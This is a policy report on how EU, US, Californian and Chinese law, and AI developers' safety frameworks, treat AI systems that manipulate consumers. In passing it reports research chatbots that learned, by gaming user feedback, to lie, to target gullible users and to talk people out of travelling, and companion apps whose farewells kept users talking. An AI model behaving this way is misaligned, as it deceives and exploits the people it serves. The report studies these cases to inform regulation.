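Measuring only sales would repeat the problem that Fang and colleagues had, because information and pressure both raise sales. A month or two later, the retailer would therefore send every buyer a neutral comparison of the product with its main rivals and offer a full refund with free collection. Suppose each assistant served 100,000 people, 3,000 bought from the helpful one and 3,600 from the selling one, and 300 of the helpful assistant's buyers asked for a refund. If 360 of the selling assistant's buyers did so, the refund rate would be 10% in both groups, so the extra customers were as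 content as everyone else and the selling assistant had merely been persuasive. If 840 did, nearly all of the 600 extra sales went to people who wished they hadn't bought. The retailer could then check whether the regret was concentrated among certain customers, such as those who had mentioned money troubles or were new to the site.

A sales goal could lead an assistant to manipulate people without any instruction to do so, and retailers may well set such a goal anyway. Retailers also have the means to run the test. Some of the experiments that Fang and colleagues describe covered tens of millions of users or products, and by 2025 the platform was using generative AI in more than 60 applications.

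## What the law forbids as manipulation

If a retailer ran that experiment and found that its selling assistant mostly persuaded people who later regretted buying, it would have good evidence of manipulation, but it might not have broken any law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but regulators usually have to show that a company misled or pressured people into a decision. American federal law has no general ban on manipulation and treats it as either deception or unfair injury.

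### The AI Act's two bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system that manipulates people, but only when several conditions apply at once.

The ban applies only if the system uses a technique that is subliminal, such as an image that flashes up too briefly for anyone to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Under the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, a technique can count even if people are aware of it, as long as they can't control or resist it.

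The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. A regulator could try to prove the objective from a company's internal documents or, without them, rely on what happened to customers.

The distortion must come from "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove about one person, because nobody knows what she would otherwise have done. A randomised test can prove part of it about a group, by showing that persuasion changed people's choices. In the eBook experiment, for example, the chatbot's persuasion changed the choices of about a third of shoppers. A regulator would still have to show that it left them less able to make an informed decision, since a good argument also changes choices.

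Finally, the harm must be significant. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and according to the recitals it can build up over time. A consumer who buys the wrong $7 eBook has not suffered significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention deceptive techniques or informed decisions. A company could therefore breach it even if what it tells a desperate person is true. The recitals give extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. Loneliness and grief are not listed, although a companion app could exploit either.

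### Lawful persuasion and unintended manipulation

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025. They aren't binding, but Paul, Weiss expects courts and regulators to find them persuasive, according to its *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that, under the guidelines, an AI system breaks the law only if it distorts behaviour beyond "lawful persuasion". Persuasion is lawful when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as people get accurate information and remain free to decide.

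The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. Its users may feel unwell and stressed while quitting, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and their health benefits. A second example is a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into exercising without rest or water, and someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, even though its maker intended none of this.

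The technique in the smoking example is almost completely hidden, but the system is lawful because it leaves people better off. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation. The Commission is effectively using harm to decide which manipulation to ban.

The guidelines are less helpful on advertising. They treat personalised advertisements as not inherently manipulative, provided that they don't use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or exploit vulnerabilities, which is close to circular. They also suggest that complying with data protection law reduces the risk of manipulation. That is true of targeted messages, but it doesn't help with the grocery firm's alarming message, which the firm wrote without using personal data.

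Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as banning a practice only if the system's provider or user intends significant harm, which might leave a company free to manipulate people for their own benefit or to improve a service. That reading is hard to reconcile with the well-being chatbot, and it conflicts with the recitals, which don't require anyone to have intended the harm. The guidelines also mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming people's feedback, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. The better reading is that a company can't defend itself by saying that its software learned the tactic on its own.

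*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, criticised the requirement of significant harm because harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. The final text partly addresses this by allowing for harm that builds up in one person over time, but it less clearly covers a loss of 50 cents for each of a million shoppers. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argued that the law should also count lost time as a harm and consider systems that change what people want. Maria, whose video app gave her a taste for conspiracy theories, would have trouble showing significant harm under the final text.

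Since 2 August 2025, companies that breach either ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced such a fine yet, and the meaning of "significant" remains largely untested.

### The average consumer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on unfair selling since 2005, applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, with or without AI. It forbids misleading practices and aggressive ones, which include harassment and undue influence, and it has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Any other practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that traders owe their customers and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The AI Act's phrase about impairing an informed decision comes almost unchanged from this directive,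 but the directive does not require significant harm.

EU law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Critics complained for years that such a person would see through most of the tricks that work on real consumers. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice held that the average consumer need not be perfectly rational and that cognitive biases can impair her decisions. The ruling doesn't outlaw every appeal to a bias, because a court must still find that the particular practice was likely to distort her behaviour.

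A test based on the average consumer can miss a practice that works on only a few people. The simulated therapy chatbot, for example, gave 98 per cent of its users sound advice. To address this, the directive lets courts take the viewpoint of a vulnerable group instead, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on its members. But the group has to be "clearly identifiable", and its members have to be vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Software that finds susceptible people one at a time, from how they write, may not be targeting any group that a court would recognise. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) therefore asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online.

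The rule against aggressive practices is more flexible. When courts decide whether a trader has used undue influence, they consider whether it knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgment, and whether it put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. These provisions cover much more than deception and have been law for two decades.

In 2021 consumer groups complained about how hard it was to cancel Amazon Prime, the company's paid membership scheme. After talks with the European Commission and national authorities, Amazon agreed in July 2022, about 15 months after the complaints, to let European customers cancel in two clicks.

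### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no harm threshold and requires no proof of intent, so it is the existing EU rule closest to the view that manipulation is defined by how an influence works.

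Article 25, however, applies only to platforms that publish other people's content or offers, such as social networks and marketplaces, and not to a shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes practices that the directive or data protection law already covers. The directive covers nearly everything a trader does to sell something, which leaves little for Article 25 to cover in commerce.

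The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive and manipulative design at least once. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for a blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. That case concerned deception, so it doesn't show how the Commission would treat an interface that manipulates people without misleading them.

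### The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would close much of this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly, without 27 national versions. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the directive's main rules would carry over. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer because the law would also cover ordinary shops.

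The European Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of German researchers' reactions, cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the article would apply to every trader with an online interface. A regulator would not have to prove intent or significant harm.

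The general ban comes with a blacklist of ten designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups among them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also includes fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, accepts that existing law often forbids such designs. But regulators have had to prove unfairness through a complex legal assessment each time, and the designs have spread anyway.

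A fixed list of banned designs is a weak defence against software that develops new tactics. When researchers stopped the simulated booking chatbot from lying about tickets, training produced one that talked people out of travelling, which no list of ten designs would have included. The proposal would help by letting the Commission add designs without a new law, but an A/B test can replace a design in a week. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how far the Commission may extend bans without the legislature. Sibony and colleagues want a broader power to update the whole blacklist, including its entries on offline selling.

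The draft defers to the Digital Services Act where the two overlap. But Article 25 of that act excludes whatever the 2005 directive covers, and the draft would turn references to the directive into references to the new law. Read literally, each rule could defer to the other when a marketplace manipulates its customers. Lawmakers presumably don't want that result, and they still have time to prevent it.

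### Profiled advertising and individual prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Online platforms must already follow similar rules, which the proposal would extend to other traders.

The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities more generally, as Busch, Fletcher and Ledger had recommended, but Article 12 leaves this ban out. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026), the journalist Sebastian Meineck complains that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. He would ban tracking and profiling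 for advertising altogether and let companies match advertisements to the page or app instead, such as sports goods in a fitness app.

Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Anna, who would pay 10 for a product that Ben values at 7, is neither a minor nor vulnerable, so a firm could still charge her more. New York City's ban would protect her because it covers all shoppers. Article 13 leaves open whether paying more is itself a harm. The ban would stop few of the price differences that people complain about if paying more doesn't count as harm. Counting it would extend the ban to most increases for vulnerable customers while still letting a firm offer them lower prices, which seems a sensible result.

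Neither article would require a company to collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. For advertising and prices, this answers the industry's objection that firms would have to monitor customers more closely to protect them. But it also means a company would be safer not knowing. In one version of the therapy experiment, the chatbot learned to identify gullible users by their favourite colour, which differed from that of the other users, and to target them. Nobody at a company running such a system would know with reasonable certainty that a particular customer was vulnerable, even though the software treated her as vulnerable.

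### Misfortune and circumstance

The directive's general test of vulnerability, in Article 5(3), currently recognises only "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a new version would replace infirmity with disability and add misfortunes and other circumstances "of such gravity as to impair" a customer's judgment. The wording on misfortunes and circumstances comes from the directive's existing rule on aggressive practices, where courts use it to assess undue influence. The change would make it relevant to every kind of unfair practice.

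Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that vulnerability can come from what is happening in someone's life as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied. She argues that the division between average and vulnerable consumers is hard to maintain, because money worries, exhaustion, distress and loneliness change how people respond to commercial pressure, and companies can now detect these states and adapt to them.

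Much depends on the word "gravity". A recent bereavement would probably qualify. A fight with a spouse, as in Calo's example, probably would not, and neither would tiredness at the end of the day, although tired people are presumably easier to sell to. A court could still protect tired or upset consumers by finding that the average consumer is sometimes in that state. That would fit the Compass Banca ruling, but it would depend on how the court interpreted the law in each case.

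### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and another recent one, on protecting children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

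A related clause, Article 3(3), confirms that continuing to use a service can be a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects. Regulators could then apply the rules on misleading and manipulative design even where there is no purchase. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" affects the user's decision whether to keep using it, and so might breach Article 10 even if the user never pays.

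For addictive features themselves, the main duty would be to let people turn them off. The Commission had considered going further. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports that disabling such features by default was an option under discussion in early 2025. The impact assessment rejected turning them off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

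Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept. She notes that 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features off by default, though the respondents don't represent the public. Research on defaults is better evidence that the decision matters, since people tend to keep whatever setting they find. Under the proposal, most people will probably keep autoplay, including many who would not have turned it on.

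That inertia is also a reason to be cautious about turning features off by default, because some people would never turn on features they would have enjoyed. Companies could instead ask each new user once whether they want a feature, without highlighting either answer. But Domínguez de Olazábal and Meineck both fear a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tiresome and people blamed the law. Article 29, which forbids designs that undermine the new rules, might prevent some of this. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants lawmakers to make clear that an off switch is no defence if the feature is manipulative under Article 10.

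Opponents object to the whole category of addictive design. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls it "made-up" because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and nobody has shown clinically that these features cause one. It adds that a definition based on excessive use could include books and television. The medical objection is a good reason to avoid the word "addictive", but someone without a disorder can still want to stop scrolling, and an off switch would help her too. The comparison with books is a stronger objection, since the law gives companies little guidance on how much use is excessive. Books still differ from these features, because a novelist can't test many endings on each reader to find the one that keeps her reading longest.

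In a policy brief written before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Their argument is close to the view that a system's purpose determines where optimisation becomes manipulation, and the proposal adopts little of it. None of these four articles limits what a company may train its software to maximise. A company could still score its chatbot on minutes of use, as long as it avoided the banned designs and gave people an off switch.

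The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimate that online problems cost consumers €7.9 billion a year. The Commission would also gain the power to fine companies itself, by up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, for breaches across the EU.

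### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves a false overall impression. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

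American law therefore combines a version of the harm view with the view that rules against deception are enough. Its standard of "substantial injury" may turn out to protect consumers more than the AI Act's "significant harm". Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A false "only two left" notice that costs a million shoppers 50 cents each could qualify, and it would also be deceptive.

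Congress also passed a law specifically for subscriptions sold online, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

The FTC used both laws against Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to leave. To cancel online, a customer had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the process Iliad, apparently after Homer's long poem. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms, and left the other claims for trial.

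Amazon settled within days of the trial opening, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each, which few people would sue over. The company also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel that isn't difficult, costly or time-consuming. It began sending automatic refunds in November 2025, and other eligible customers had until 27 July 2026 to claim theirs.

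The case shows that a regulator can win a great deal against a manipulative design without a law that mentions manipulation. But the FTC had a specific statute on subscriptions to rely on. In July 2025, an appeals court struck down the agency's broader rule on easy cancellation because the agency had skipped a required step in making it.

### The cancellation message under each law

The plain message would be lawful everywhere. Whether the alarming one would be lawful depends almost entirely on how often delivery slots run out. The table shows the likely result if the firm sends the alarming message to every departing customer.

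| Law | If slots rarely run out | If slots often run out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably lawful, because a membership fee is not significant harm | Lawful |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably unlawful, because it misleads | Lawful |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Does not apply to a shop selling its own goods | Does not apply |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably unlawful under Article 10 | Lawful if shown once, but repeated appeals may be on the blacklist |
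| American federal law | Probably unlawful, because it deceives | Lawful |

The AI Act might not apply if employees wrote both messages and a simple A/B test compared them, because the firm may not have used an AI system. Consumer law would apply whether a person or a language model wrote the messages.

Now suppose the firm sends the warning only to members it has identified as housebound. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act lists disability as a vulnerability, but the loss is probably still too small for the Act to apply. Under the directive, a court could ask how the message would affect the average housebound customer. That customer has more reason to panic, so the firm would find a misleading warning harder to defend. If slots do run out, the warning is true and especially useful to these members. The firm might still breach Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act by using health data to choose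 them, if a retention message counts as advertising.

A pre-selected "pause for a month" on the cancellation page would be risky under most of these laws. The proposed act would require companies to let people cancel online in a few clicks and would ban pre-ticked extras. In the United States, the FTC could argue that a customer who overlooked the setting never gave informed consent to the charge five weeks later.

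The laws differ most over the airline assistant that truthfully reminds a customer of her money troubles to persuade her to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. American regulators would struggle to bring a case, because nobody deceived her and she could have avoided the loss by choosing the refund. The AI Act protects people in a specific economic situation, but a court would have to decide whether losing $270 is significant harm to someone who can barely pay her bills. The directive's rule on aggressive practices fits best, because the airline knew about her hardship and used it to press her. A court would still have to decide whether that pressure was undue influence and whether her situation was grave enough to impair her judgment.

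## How rules separate narrow systems from consumer-facing ones

A regulator who applied any of those laws to the airline would be judging what its assistant had already done to a customer. Other rules sort AI systems in advance, so that companies have to test, document or label the risky ones and can use the rest freely. Lawmakers and AI companies can sort systems by domain, capability or contact. Domain is the field in which someone uses the system, such as hiring or lending. Capability is how many kinds of task it can do and how well. Contact is whether and how it deals directly with the public.

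| System | Breadth | Influence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow: it orders deliveries | Almost none on customers, some on drivers |
| Feed ranker | Narrow: it orders videos | Large: it affects what millions of people watch, and for how long |
| Companion chatbot | Fairly broad: it can discuss almost anything, though people use it mainly for company | Large for users who grow attached to it |
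| General assistant | Broad: it writes, advises, codes and searches | Varies with the user and with the instructions of the company deploying it |

The range of tasks an AI system can do is a poor guide to how much it influences consumers. A feed ranker like the one in Maria's video app can't write a sentence, but it could change what she wants to watch. A general model that a laboratory uses only to write its own software can do far more and may never reach a consumer. Regulators who sorted systems by capability would examine the laboratory's model closely and ignore the ranker, while sorting by contact with consumers would lead them to do the opposite. Sorting by domain might lead them to ignore both, since neither entertainment nor in-house programming sounds dangerous.

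### The AI Act's list of domains

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by domain. Its strictest rules are the bans in Article 5. High-risk systems come next, and their makers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act requires only transparency for chatbots and some other systems, and it imposes few or no duties for most remaining AI.

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, or if Annex III lists its intended use. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

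The grocery firm's route planner is not on the list. It would be if it also assigned rounds to drivers based on their behaviour at work, because the employment entry includes allocating tasks on that basis. Customers would not notice the change, but drivers would have good reason to want the protection.

Article 6(3) exempts systems whose use is on the list but that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because they perform only "a narrow procedural task". The Act's recitals mention software that finds duplicates among a large number of applications. A system can also qualify if it improves work that a person has already finished, flags departures from past decisions for a person to review, or prepares material for a later assessment. The system's maker must record why the exemption applies.

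The exemption doesn't apply to software that profiles people. It can cover software that finds duplicate job applications, but not software that sorts candidates by how likely they are to accept a low salary, even if a manager reads every application. This rule is sensible because software can evaluate people while doing a task that looks clerical. But it also excludes harmless tools from the exemption. A recruiter might use software to predict when each candidate is most likely to answer the phone. If that software counts as a recruitment system, its maker would have to meet the high-risk duties however little harm it could do.

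Profiling removes an exemption only for uses already on the high-risk list, so it doesn't make other systems high-risk. The ranker in Maria's app infers her tastes from everything she watches, but it isn't high-risk, because ranking videos isn't on the list.

### Where recommenders and advertising fall

Most recommender systems and advertising are outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final Act left them out.

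There are a few exceptions. The high-risk list includes targeted job advertisements, as part of recruitment, and software that sets individual prices for life and health insurance, though not for groceries. It also includes systems that recognise emotions, but only if they work from biometric data. A companion app that infers from a user's voice that she is sad could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from what she types is not, even though the typed version may be at least as useful to a company that wants to keep her talking.

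The entry on elections comes closest to separating optimisation from influence, a distinction the Act does not make for shopping. It covers AI intended to influence how people vote, but leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for campaign logistics. An AI system that plans canvassers' routes is therefore not high-risk, but one that writes messages designed to win over individual voters is.

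The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their recommenders show users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess the risks their systems pose to society. For feed rankers, the number of users is a much better basis for setting duties than how narrow or general the system is. It works less well for small companion apps, because an app with 50,000 lonely users could do them serious harm.

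The high-risk list also handles general assistants awkwardly, because it depends on what a system is for. An assistant meant for everything isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to screen job applicants. But an employer that adapts it for that purpose can become legally responsible as though it had made a high-risk system. In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) argues that outdated beliefs about how data, capability and harm relate shaped the EU's first approach to general-purpose AI. She uses AI companions to illustrate the harm that such gaps in the law allow.

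EU lawmakers later added separate rules that classify general-purpose models by capability. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These rules exclude models used only for research and development before release, so the laboratory's model may fall outside them as well.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

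The high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the first substantive amendment to the AI Act moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that duties for AI built into regulated products now start in 2028. The amendment took effect six days before the old deadline. The EU had separated it from a wider package and hurried it through to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

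The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50, anyone who makes a system intended to interact directly with people must make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Cobalt says this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, so makers of shop chatbots already have to comply, while makers of software that rejects job applicants have another year before the high-risk duties apply to them. Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines in July on both Article 50 and the high-risk categories.

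Article 50 is easy to follow and useful against chatbots that pass as human, but it does much less about other kinds of manipulation. People who open a companion app know they are talking to software, and the manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment still kept participants talking. The airline customer could know that the assistant was a machine without knowing that the airline had told it to promote vouchers. Article 50 probably doesn't cover Maria's feed, since she watches what the ranker chooses and never converses with it.

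### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, sorts chatbots by the relationship they can have with a user. Its text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI where they might think otherwise, have a plan for conversations about suicide, and report to the state each year.

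California's companion chatbot law exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. A video game bot is also exempt if it sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists a third exemption, for stand-alone consumer devices that don't sustain a relationship or draw emotional responses from users. In July 2025, the bill exempted only customer-service bots, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so legislators added the other exemptions in the last months before it passed.

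Outside those exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether the law covers it, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, which expects more chatbots to meet the definition as they improve. The law is about contact with users, but its definition also depends on what a chatbot can do. Built In counts ChatGPT as a companion chatbot when people can use it for personal conversation, even though most of them may use it for other tasks. New York's earlier law is slightly narrower because it also refers to whether a chatbot keeps a user's history or starts conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

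Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that it might cover ordinary business assistants that did anything beyond customer service or support. The grocery firm's chatbot would be exempt while it dealt with late deliveries. If it also chatted about recipes and remembered that a customer's daughter had just left home, a lawyer could argue that it had become a companion, and the firm might then need a suicide protocol. A chatbot that remembers such things will sometimes hear from people in distress, so a basic plan for those conversations is a modest requirement for a company that wants its software to seem friendly, even if it sounds excessive for a chatbot that discusses recipes.

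SB 243 has a more serious gap because it exempts customer-service bots. The airline's assistant is therefore exempt even when it uses a customer's money troubles against her. The exemption rests on the assumption that people are safe from emotional pressure in commercial conversations, but a company often has most to gain from applying pressure there.

The law also does not forbid a companion chatbot from saying "one more thing" to a user who is trying to leave. An earlier version of the bill would have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law covers many of the chatbots that could manipulate people by exploiting attachment, but does little to limit this tactic.

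### Human-like services in China

China's rules cover similar products but put more weight on what a service provides. Five government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The agencies were concerned about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. The rules took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

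The December 2025 draft covered AI that communicates and thinks in human-like ways and engages in emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) couldn't tell whether this meant only companions or nearly all chatbots. The draft excluded companies' in-house tools and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final version applies only to services with ongoing emotional interaction. Its examples of services without such interaction are customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants and education.

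This should spare a general assistant that answers questions about tax, but the outcome is less clear when the same assistant comforts a lonely user every night. California's rules probably cover that assistant for all users because of what it can do. In China, coverage seems to depend on whether its maker is providing emotional interaction. That test is fairer but harder to apply, since the same product can be a work tool for one person and a companion for another.

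China's exclusions may also be slightly narrower than California's. Latham & Watkins give customer service as an example of a service without ongoing emotional interaction, so a customer-service bot that built a relationship with shoppers might no longer be excluded. A single conversation about a refund would still fall outside the rules, however hard the assistant pressed the customer. A feed ranker would also fall outside them, because it doesn't simulate a person.

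### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

The largest AI developers have their own policies for deciding, based on a model's capabilities, when it needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the capabilities its policy covers. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the change builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

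Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the changes are reasonably likely to cause extra harm "at severe scale".

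Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. In April 2026 it introduced lower warning levels for some other dangers, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a highly manipulative model, reasoning that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) also connects the threshold to its experiments on manipulation with Gemini.

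The policy treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", a term that fits a foreign government spreading propaganda better than an ordinary paying customer, such as a retailer with a sales target. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It wouldn't need those safeguards for a model that stayed inside the company. The policy also treats a small private release as less risky than a large public one, so although it is based on capability, it takes some account of how many people a model reaches.

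### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

By contrast, the new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the dangers the company tracks before releasing a model. It came out in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind set its threshold. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

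Under that version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same thing with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to put right. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

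OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't "fit the criteria for inclusion", without addressing each criterion. Under its own definition, that is hard to dispute for consumer manipulation. Even the European Commission's estimate of the harm from online problems of every kind, €7.9 billion a year, is far below OpenAI's threshold. Manipulation also tends to work gradually, and a company can refund a customer. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot persuades people, but nobody has shown that a high score predicts thousands of deaths.

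OpenAI also argued that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its published rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks and treating it as a matter for society, regulators or its existing policies.

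The eBook experiment gives OpenAI's argument some support, because the chatbots had little effect on shoppers until the researchers told them to persuade. A test before release can show that a model can persuade shoppers, but not which companies will tell it to. That is a reason to watch how businesses use the model, but the safeguards OpenAI listed in 2025 concentrated on politics.

OpenAI added manipulation back to its policies in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. It focuses mainly on influence operations and elections when describing this risk. The framework sets severity tiers for at least some forms of the other three dangers but none for manipulation, which OpenAI expects to deal with mostly by monitoring models after release.

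This document sets a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Amazon's refunds to Prime customers came to $1.5 billion, so a similar case involving a chatbot could pass the financial threshold, but only if several years of misleading enrolments counted as one incident.

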